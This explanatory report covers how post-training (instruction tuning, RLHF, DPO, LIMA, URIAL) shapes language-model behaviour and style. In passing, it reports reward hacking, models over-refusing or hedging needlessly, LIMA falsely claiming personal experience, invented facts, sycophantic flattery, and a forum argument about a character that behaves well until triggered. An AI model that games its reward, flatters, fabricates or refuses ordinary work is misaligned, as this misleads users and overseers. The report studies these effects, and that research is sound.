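# Shaping the output style of language models with instruction tuning, preference data and reward models

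## How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pre-training, and a model with no further training is called a base model. A base model writes fluently and holds a great deal of information, but it has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

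Developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant by training it further. All training after pre-training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, which uses example requests paired with good answers, and preference training, which moves the model toward answers that people or other models preferred. Developers use post-training to make the model useful and safe, and also to shape its style, such as how long its replies are, how often it uses bulleted lists, and how warm it sounds.

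### One request, two models

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the company's base model GPT-3 that had undergone instruction tuning and preference training. To show the difference, OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four more requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continuing with relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered in one sentence that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

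GPT-3's output was a reasonable next-token prediction, because a line like that on a web page could easily belong to a list of essay topics, where another topic is a likely next line. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, similarly explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model continues the pattern as if the request were text on a random page. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a shorter example, in which a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A user can often still get an answer by first writing a few questions with their answers, so that an answer becomes the natural continuation.

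### Demonstrations, comparisons, optimisation

The standard route from GPT-3's kind of reply to InstructGPT's has three stages.

Developers first train the base model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers written by people or, more often now, by another model. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but as Lambert explains, developers count only the errors on the answer, so the model learns to write replies rather than requests. They also put special marker tokens around each turn. After enough examples, the model reliably follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn with an answer and then a marker that ends it. Practitioners also call this stage supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

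A demonstration shows one good answer but not which other answers would have been worse. Comparisons supply that information. The tuned model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a labeller picks the better one, creating a preference pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many such pairs to score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. The trained reward model can score answers that no person has read.

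In the optimisation stage, the tuned model, now called the policy, writes answers to new requests. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement, so a policy optimised hard enough will gain reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure, a problem known as reward hacking. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts too far from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

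*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, replaces the last two stages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents a loss that is computed directly on the preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the method needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning step. It still uses the reference model and the preference data, including any quirks the labellers had. Lambert reports that DPO produced no notable model for months, until developers found in late 2023 that it needed a lower learning rate.

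### The InstructGPT study

The three-stage recipe for a general assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Researchers had already used human preferences to train simulated robots, Atari-playing programs and text summarisers. The OpenAI team applied the idea to the wide range of requests its customers typed in, including brainstorming, rewriting and short stories.

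About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, labelled the data. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and about three quarters were under 35. The contractors agreed with one another on roughly 73 percent of comparisons, and most comparisons received only one label. The "human feedback" was therefore the judgement of a few dozen people working from OpenAI's written instructions, as Ouyang and colleagues point out.

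The datasets were small compared with those used in pre-training. The demonstration set had about 13,000 prompts, the comparison set 33,000 and the reinforcement learning set 31,000. The reinforcement learning set had no human labels. Labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each comparison prompt, so there were about ten times as many pairs as prompts. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that contractors had written and 88 for customers' prompts. The reward model correctly predicted about 72 percent of the choices made by the labellers whose rankings it was trained on, close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

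The team's main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge, here a labeller, prefers one model's answer to another's. A win rate of 50 percent means the two models are level. The labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, InstructGPT won 85 percent of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71 percent when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, so a good prompt closed part of the gap. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of comparisons with the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences.

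Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, nearly half of which asked for open-ended writing, but that does not mean the small model knew more. The training also lowered scores on several standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | Same, with pre-training text mixed in |
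|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax. They reduced it by continuing to train on some pre-training text during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained this way.

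Part of the loss may come from the form of the answers. DROP and SQuAD compare a model's output with a short reference answer, so a model that answers in full sentences can score lower even if it knows just as much. In the same study, when the prompt includes worked examples, InstructGPT scores 33.3 on DROP against GPT-3's 35.3, and the two are level on SQuAD, which is consistent with this explanation. InstructGPT still trails in translation (36.8 against 39.9), so the form of the answers probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

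### Pipelines since then

One of the two biggest changes is in who labels the preference data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family that goes through instruction tuning, DPO and then a further round of reinforcement learning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its preference data consists of 125,000 pairs labelled by a fixed rule, 125,000 labelled by a GPT judge, and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. OpenAI used 40 contractors, whereas the Allen Institute for AI, which leads Olmo, relied mostly on a language model and a fixed rule. Demonstrations have also shifted from people to models. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, most of them from other models.

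The other change is the checkable reward. For a maths problem with a known answer, or code that has to pass tests, a program can check whether the output is right without a reward model. Lambert describes how training with these rewards grew from a stage with about 10,000 prompts in Tülu 3 to the main training stage of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Several 2026 recipes go further and train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3), then use them all to teach one final model. Checking a maths answer for correctness doesn't reward a pleasing style. But no program can determine which of two replies to a worried student is better, so for requests like that developers still depend on the preferences of people or models.

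### Style and substance

Style means the features of an answer that can change while its informational content stays the same, such as length, lists, bold text, tone and word choice. Substance is whether the answer is correct, complete and does what the user asked. The same feature can therefore be style or substance, depending on the request. If a user asks why the sky is blue and gets five bullet points, the bullets are style, but if the user asked for five bullet points, even a good paragraph fails on substance.

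IFEval, a test introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), falls entirely on the substance side of that line, although almost everything it measures would otherwise count as style. It has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit, an exact number of bullet points, a ban on commas, or a reply entirely in JSON (a data format). The score is either the share of prompts on which a model follows every instruction or the share of individual instructions it follows. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 77 percent on the first measure and 84 percent on the second. Zhou and colleagues also report a "loose" score, for which the program strips bold markers and can drop the first or last line, so that an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" does not make an otherwise compliant reply fail. Loose scoring can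 wrongly pass some replies, since cutting a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

IFEval does not test whether an answer is good, and one of the InstructGPT samples shows why that matters. The prompt supplied a news passage on the American job market and asked for one bullet point on a positive trend and one on a negative trend, with specified hyphens, capitals and full stops. GPT-3 continued the article. InstructGPT produced two properly punctuated bullets that would pass a format checker, but the first claimed that recent job gains had been larger than in earlier months, when the passage reported that gains had slowed.

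Models with similar IFEval scores can also have very different win rates. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 32B scores 82 on IFEval and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scores 79. On AlpacaEval, which measures a length-corrected win rate with a language model as judge, they score 82 and 26.

Length is the hardest feature to classify. Lambert illustrates format with two answers to a question about sleeping better. The plain answer recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The elaborate one has headings, bold text and numbered steps, but also adds morning light, less alcohol, getting up when unable to sleep, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Someone who prefers the second answer might be rewarding the formatting or the extra advice, and the label is the same either way. A reward model trained on many such labels may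 come to use length or bold text as a proxy for substance. A surface feature is a measurable element of style that can serve as such a proxy.

### Two open questions

The InstructGPT results are mixed on whether this training improves the content of answers or only their style. On tasks where a reply should use only the supplied text, OpenAI found invented information in 41 percent of GPT-3's outputs, 8 percent after training on demonstrations and 17 percent for InstructGPT. Preference training thus made invention more common than it was after demonstrations alone, even though labellers preferred the result. But it helped on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where 22 percent of answers were truthful and informative for GPT-3, 21 percent after demonstrations and 41 percent for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that the model hedged too much. Asked what happens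 when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that the outcome was impossible to predict accurately. They suspected the cause was their instructions, which told labellers to reward humility. The reward model may have learned to favour humble wording as well as actual humility.

OpenAI suggested that post-training mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, since it used less than 2 percent of the computing and data of pre-training. Lambert gives an example that fits this view. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then runs on into executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, built on that base model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The base model already had the fact, and post-training taught it to stop after answering. Yet Lambert rejects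 the stronger view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that post-training mainly selects a format and a style. He points to base models that score higher on a range of reasoning tests after reinforcement learning on maths problems, and he expects post-training to mostly unlock existing abilities only where it is light. Post-training took about 5 percent of the total computing for DeepSeek R1, and the share has been rising since.

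## Getting instruction-following from prompts and demonstrations

In OpenAI's study, a well-written prompt closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without changing the model's parameters. Other researchers have since tested how well a base model can follow instructions without preference data, using better prompts, a few hundred demonstrations, or training data that has little to do with assistants. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used base models that are now several generations old, though some researchers have since repeated parts of the work on newer models.

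### A prompt with three examples

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put a fixed text called URIAL before every request. The text gives a general description of a helpful, polite and honest assistant, followed by three example requests with answers. It is 1,011 tokens long. The user's request comes next, and a base model's most likely continuation is a fourth answer in the same style.

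The team wrote the three answers in the style of ChatGPT. Each restates the question in a friendly way, uses numbered points where a list suits the request, and ends with a short summary. The requests cover renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last request comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and offers better ideas.

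Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 harmful requests for safety. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Request in a plain template | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
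| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4's own answers scored about 4.8. On this test, two base models given a 1,000-token prompt did slightly better than the assistants their developers had made from them.

Style accounts for much of the gain. Given examples with plain answers and no description of an assistant, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18, and its answers averaged 87 words, compared with 200 with URIAL. URIAL also raised the factuality score from 3.56 to 4.16, although the model's knowledge was the same. Longer answers may have let the model use more of that knowledge, or GPT-4 may have given better marks to answers that looked better. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Human annotators agreed with the GPT judgements on 88 percent of pairs, but they may also have preferred answers that looked better.

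Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 marks both answers out of ten.

| Base model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned version, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned version, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
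| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version only on first answers, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. With the Llama 3 models and GPT-4, it trailed by a point or more. It did worse on follow-up questions with every model, probably because none of its three examples includes a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding randomly chosen examples from a high-quality dataset helped a little, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30 examples.

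They also found that much of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues had sampled from the models, always taking the most probable token and penalising repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. With more random sampling, the base model without examples did much worse, while the tuned version hardly changed. So fine-tuning also makes a model's less probable tokens acceptable, which matters for a product that samples with some randomness.

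A later method, *RIDE* (2025), restyles the examples further. Its tests still use Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B v0.1 and OLMo-7B, so they don't show whether prompting has kept up with newer assistants. Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, which they thought coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need.

### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues tried prompting because of an earlier step in the same study, in which they measured how a base model and its tuned version differ at each token. They had the tuned model answer a request, always taking its most probable token. Then, for each position in the answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

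The base rank η at position *t* is the rank of *o*ₜ in the base model's distribution P(· | *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁), where *q* is the request and *o*₁, *o*₂, … are the tokens of the tuned model's answer. A position is unshifted if η = 1, meaning that both models rank the same token first. It is marginal if η is 2 or 3, and shifted if η is greater than 3, in which case the base model would be unlikely to produce that token.

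For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7 percent of tokens on average were unshifted, meaning that both models ranked them first, and 92.2 percent were among the base model's top three. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length all fell at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", and the first part of "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder. Two other pairs of models had similar shifted tokens. The difference between the models shrank as an answer went on. Given the words "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could often continue with a fluent answer.

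Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches the language style of an assistant. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because the base model never has to write an answer by itself. At each position it receives everything the tuned model has written so far, including any well-chosen opening, and by the middle of a numbered list there is often only one sensible next word. Even at 77.7 percent agreement, the base model would choose a different token about once every four or five tokens, and when it writes on its own, each different choice affects everything after it.

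Counting the changed tokens also gives little indication of how much each one matters. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw an analogy to chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95 percent of the time, but finding the other 5 percent may still be very hard. Some tokens that Lin and colleagues group with style also affect substance. If "sorry" replaces the first word of an answer, the user may get a refusal instead of the information.

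*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same ranking method to models trained on mathematics and reasoning with SFT and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO improved results with few changes and left the base model's general language largely intact. The study interprets those changes as corrections to the parts most relevant to mathematical reasoning. A small share of changed tokens can therefore come with better answers as well as a new tone.

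Other recent measurements agree with the original numbers, at least for ordinary instruction tuning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that disagreement between a base model and its instruction-tuned version falls as an answer proceeds and stays low. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) finds that instruction tuning barely changed the average probability of the training answers given their requests for most models, with Mistral as the exception. But an average over a long answer can hide large changes in its first few words.

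*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) measured how well OLMo 2 models keep track of objects in a story, once by asking an explicit question and once implicitly, without the question-and-answer format. Instruction tuning raised explicit scores by up to 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve implicit scores, and the smallest model's fell from 88.5 to 78.0 percent. Someone who tested only with explicit questions would have concluded that tuning had taught the models to follow a story.

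### Training that was never meant to make an assistant

If a base model already has most of what it needs to answer, even poorly designed training might bring it out. Hewitt and colleagues tried three kinds of such training on Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They used AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate to compare each resulting model with the same base model after normal instruction tuning on about 1,000 demonstrations. Without further training, the base models had win rates of 2.4 and 4.7 percent.

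The first experiment trained models only on answers, with the requests removed. Each training example contained just the marker for the assistant's turn and an answer. Instruction tuning raises the probability of an answer given its request, p(answer | request), whereas this training raises only p(answer). The resulting models still followed requests. Llama-2-7B won 43.3 percent of its comparisons and OLMo-7B won 43.7 percent, not far below an even split.

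Hewitt and colleagues then tested whether base models already connect requests to their answers. For each request, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the real answer or to a good answer to a different request. The base Llama-2-7B favored the real answer 80.4 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4 percent, so the base model could already match answers to requests. It failed to write such answers because it gave even more probability to other kinds of text, such as another question. Training on answers alone makes answers in general more probable, and the model's existing ability to match them to requests then determines which one it writes.

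The second experiment used demonstrations from a single narrow task. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Short Python programs (374) | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School mathematics problems (1,000) | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems (571) | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes (1,000) | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games (1,000) | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When asked how the American states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in prose and the one trained on Python also gave an ordinary answer, but the chess model produced a chess game. Small formatting patterns from the training data did carry over. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, as did every recipe in its training data, and the mathematics model often ended answers unrelated to mathematics with four hash signs and a number, which is how its dataset marks a final result.

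For the third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues did no training at all. They wrote a set of rules that gives every possible next token a score, turned the scores into probabilities, and multiplied these by the base model's own:

p(token) = p_base(token) × p_rules(token) / Z

Here Z rescales the products so they add up to one. One rule slowly raises the probability of ending the answer as it gets longer. Another changes the probability of 15 words by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "We" less likely, since base models often used them to refuse for no reason. The last penalises words that have already appeared. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons, up from 2.4 percent. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10 and 16 percent.

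With a win rate of 24 percent, the rule-based model still loses most comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 demonstrations. Hewitt and colleagues print three of its answers and consider only one, on the rules of kickball, really good. The experiment shows that a base model needs very little to respond to a request instead of continuing it, but needs more to respond well.

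An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently trained four newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on answers alone. Human evaluators rated an average of 90 percent of the Gemma-2-9B answers acceptable across three training sets. When the training data included refusals without the requests, the models also learned to refuse harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on the full pairs.

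An and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on a test that breaks each request into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 77 percent of the requirements after training on pairs of requests and answers, and 69 percent after training on answers alone. When one request asked for exam questions with keywords in brackets after each question, the model trained on answers alone put the keywords first. Pairs therefore seem to matter most for precise instructions, which IFEval also tests.

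### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Hewitt and colleagues took their demonstrations from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the Meta AI study that named the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", whereas alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means roughly what this report calls post-training, and a subdistribution of formats is one of the many ways of writing that a base model has learned from the web. *LIMA* adds that, if the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pre-trained model "sufficiently".

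To test it, the researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations in which the requests varied but the answers had a consistent style. Four hundred came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves.

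LIMA kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer to a highly rated question, had a score of at least 10, and was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. It dropped answers that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers, and it removed links and images but kept lists and code. The researchers also wrote answers themselves, trying to keep one tone and often acknowledging the question before answering it.

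The team then trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set, using SFT only. They couldn't use the usual measure of fit to decide when to stop, because the model's answers kept improving even as it became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text. Instead, they chose the final version by hand, using 50 test requests.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 requests and could say that neither answer was significantly better. The table shows the results in percent. Alpaca is the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 demonstrations, and DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

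| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Neither | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 |

The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They judged half excellent and found that six did not fulfill the request.

### Objections to LIMA

A forum post titled *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* called the LIMA study misleading. LIMA's abstract says that the model's answers were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, which counts ties as well as wins. The post estimates that without ties people would prefer LIMA 29 percent of the time. It also objects that the study reports no standard benchmark, such as TruthfulQA or the general-knowledge test MMLU, and that the researchers tested safety mostly on prompts they chose themselves,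 without giving the same prompts to any other model. The post concludes that the results don't establish that a small set of examples is enough.

Commenters answered some of these criticisms. One pointed out that nobody would expect this kind of training to raise MMLU scores, which measure capability, and another argued that human judgement is often more informative than a flawed benchmark. GPT-4 was also the strongest model available at the time, so losing to it was not a sign of poor performance.

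The missing benchmarks matter less now, because An and colleagues have run some on other models. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations and tested it before and after on knowledge, common sense and reasoning. Its average over six tests fell from 59.9 to 56.2, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 64.9 to 60.5. In these cases, instruction tuning made the models far better at responding to people but not at the tests. This result agrees with the first half of the hypothesis, although it doesn't show what larger and more varied post-training can add.

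The objection about the corollary is harder to answer, partly because the LIMA paper never defines "sufficiently", as the post also notes. Most of the human comparisons don't help either, because GPT-4, Claude and Bard had different base models from LIMA's, so a difference in their answers could come from pre-training, post-training or both. Only Alpaca shares LIMA's base model, and that comparison shows that 1,000 careful demonstrations can beat 52,000 weaker ones, but not that they are as good as a full post-training pipeline.

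The MT-Bench results are a fairer test because they compare a prompted base model with a tuned version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues searched for the three extra examples that raised the score most, but Llama-3.1-8B still scored only 7.81 on first answers, compared with 8.27 for the developer's tuned version. In 2024, a few examples were enough to turn a base model into a usable assistant, but not one as good as the developer's.

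The limits of LIMA's small dataset showed most clearly in safety. The dataset contained 13 demonstrations of handling harmful requests, and the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The forum post argues that no small set of good examples can fix this, because the examples are equally consistent with a character that behaves well until something triggers it. A commenter replied that eliminating bad answers was never part of the hypothesis. Both may be right, and a developer who needs reliable refusals would still have reason to train the model further.

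### Choosing demonstrations

Experiments in LIMA suggest that adding more examples of the same kind does little to improve a model. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange answers did not improve its helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT. However, a few examples of a missing skill can make a large difference. The original LIMA model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations, but after 30 example dialogues were added to its training data, it failed on 1 of 46.

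Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same sets of 3 to 4,000 examples. With high-quality data, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

These results are consistent with Tülu 3's use of about a million instruction examples. Hewitt and colleagues observe that the larger sets tend to perform better and contain reasoning chains and other behaviour that is probably rare in pre-training text. A developer needs few examples to teach a model a format, but many more to also teach it to work through long mathematics problems.

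Varied training data also helps, although the evidence is less clear. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers gave better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose titles are all "how to" questions, but LIMA acknowledges that the two sites differ in other ways. In the experiments with poems and mathematics problems, models could respond to general requests without varied training data, but they lost most comparisons with a model trained on a broad set.

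Demonstrations should have a consistent format that suits the request. In the LIMA tests, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Zhao and colleagues swapped the answers in URIAL's prompt for others and scored the first answers from Mistral-7B v0.2. The model scored 6.99 with the correct answers in the prompt, 6.24 with answers to different questions of the same kind, which had the wrong content but the right style, and 4.13 with answers to questions of another kind. Consistency also has a drawback, because the model copies accidental habits too, as the stray hash signs of the mathematics model showed.

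Developers also have to consider whether the base model has already learned the facts in a demonstration. Suppose an answer gives the founding date of an obscure company, and the base model never learned it. Training on that answer makes the date more likely, but it also trains the model to give a specific date it hasn't learned, and the model may then make up dates for other companies. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning made fabrication more common. One precaution is to check which questions the base model can already answer, and to write demonstrations that answer "I don't know" to the ones it can't.

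Demonstrations can also lead a model to claim experiences it can't have had. When a user asked LIMA what to slip into a barking dog's food, the reply began, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." Only a person could truthfully write that. The team had removed first-person answers from LIMA's Stack Exchange data, so the claim may have come from other demonstrations or from pre-training.

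Tuning can also displace facts a model had learned. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B prompted with URIAL correctly gave the new name, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned version answered no.

The 2026 layer study suggests that such damage might occur in the final layers. In OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B, the internal representations of the base and SFT versions were nearly identical through most of the network but diverged sharply in the final layers. The researchers believe that new information overwrites old features there. When they tuned only the middle layers of OLMo 2 7B, it solved 37.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28 percent when they applied the same kind of tuning to every layer.

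### What a base model has already seen

Base models learn something about being an assistant from pretraining, although all of these experiments treat them as if they had learned nothing about it. An and colleagues point out that ordinary web text includes many question-and-answer threads from sites such as Stack Exchange, from which a model can learn that a helpful answer tends to follow a question.

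Base models also contain helpful characters that post-training can build on. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a tuned model's internal activity that corresponds to its default assistant persona. When the researchers pushed the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B in that direction and had them complete a self-description, the models tended to write as helpful kinds of people. The study suggests that the assistant persona comes mostly from these human characters and becomes associated with being an AI during post-training.

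Many developers now add instruction data before post-training. Some of it goes into the last part of pre-training, and some into a separate stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which models needed much less instruction tuning afterwards when about 1 percent of the training samples were instruction data.

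The amounts can be far larger than any of the demonstration sets above. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of about 60 billion tokens, 30 percent of them general chat, including multi-turn dialogue and instruction-following. That is roughly 18 billion tokens before SFT starts, or 24,000 times the size of LIMA's dataset. Web text collected since late 2022 may also contain unintentionally included copies of chatbot conversations.

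*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often base models tried to answer a question instead of continuing it. Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often when the question was in a suitable template. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time without a template, and less often with one.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) reports a similar difference. Reinforcement learning worked when started directly from Qwen2.5 base models, but the same procedure failed on Llama 3. The researchers suspect this is because Qwen2.5's pre-training text included question-and-answer pairs written by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models. If so, the Qwen2.5 "base" models had already learned from an assistant, and getting good answers from them with a short prompt would be little evidence of what plain web text can teach.

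Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo-7B alongside Llama-2-7B to check whether instruction data in pre-training explained their results. OLMo's developers had not deliberately included such data, while too little of Llama-2's training data was public to rule it out. The two models gave similar results, so deliberately added instruction data can't fully explain them.

For models whose training data is secret, *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024) recommends testing the pre-trained model on the evaluation data before fine-tuning. If the model can reproduce the requests, or keeps choosing the same answer letter when the options are in a different order, it was probably trained on that data.

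## Collecting comparisons: what human raters and AI judges reward

A developer who wants to shape a model's style with preference pairs has to tell the labellers what to prefer.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant whose responses are short, plain and free of flattery. Labellers could interpret those words differently, so the developer first writes a guideline. In it, the developer might ask labellers to prefer responses that start with the answer, use bullets only for lists, and never praise the user or the question. The guideline also needs a rule against omitting necessary warnings to save space, because otherwise labellers would favour the shortest response even when it leaves one out.

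The model's answers to each request must also differ in the feature the developer cares about. If the model always flatters the user, both answers in every pair contain flattery, and the labels contain no information about it. The developer may have to use a hidden instruction to ask for some answers without flattery, or remove the flattery from some by hand. The labeller then applies the guideline to each pair.

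A user might write, "I always add salt to make the water boil faster. Does it work?" The table shows two pairs that follow the guideline equally well.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pair | No. A pinch of salt makes no noticeable difference. Add it for the taste. | What a thoughtful question! No. A pinch of salt makes no noticeable difference. Add it for the taste. |
| Mixed pair | No. A pinch of salt makes no noticeable difference. Add it for the taste. | What a thoughtful question! Yes, salt is a great trick: (1) the water boils sooner, (2) you save energy, (3) the food tastes better. |

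In the clean pair, both answers have the same content, but the rejected one opens with praise. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns little except that praise lowers the score. The rejected answer is still one sentence longer, and the developer can remove that difference by adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the preferred answer. This produces a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single surface feature.

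In the mixed pair, the rejected answer is also wrong and longer, uses a list, and agrees with the user. A reward model trained on enough pairs like this might learn to penalise praise, but it might also learn to penalise lists in recipes or favour answers that contradict people who are right. Most real pairs are mixed because two freely written answers nearly always differ in several ways. Researchers have measured the resulting imbalances in public collections such as Skywork's.

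### Training a character on purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their assistants to have a certain character, but neither has published the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They gave three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a loving, a sycophantic and a deliberately harmful one.

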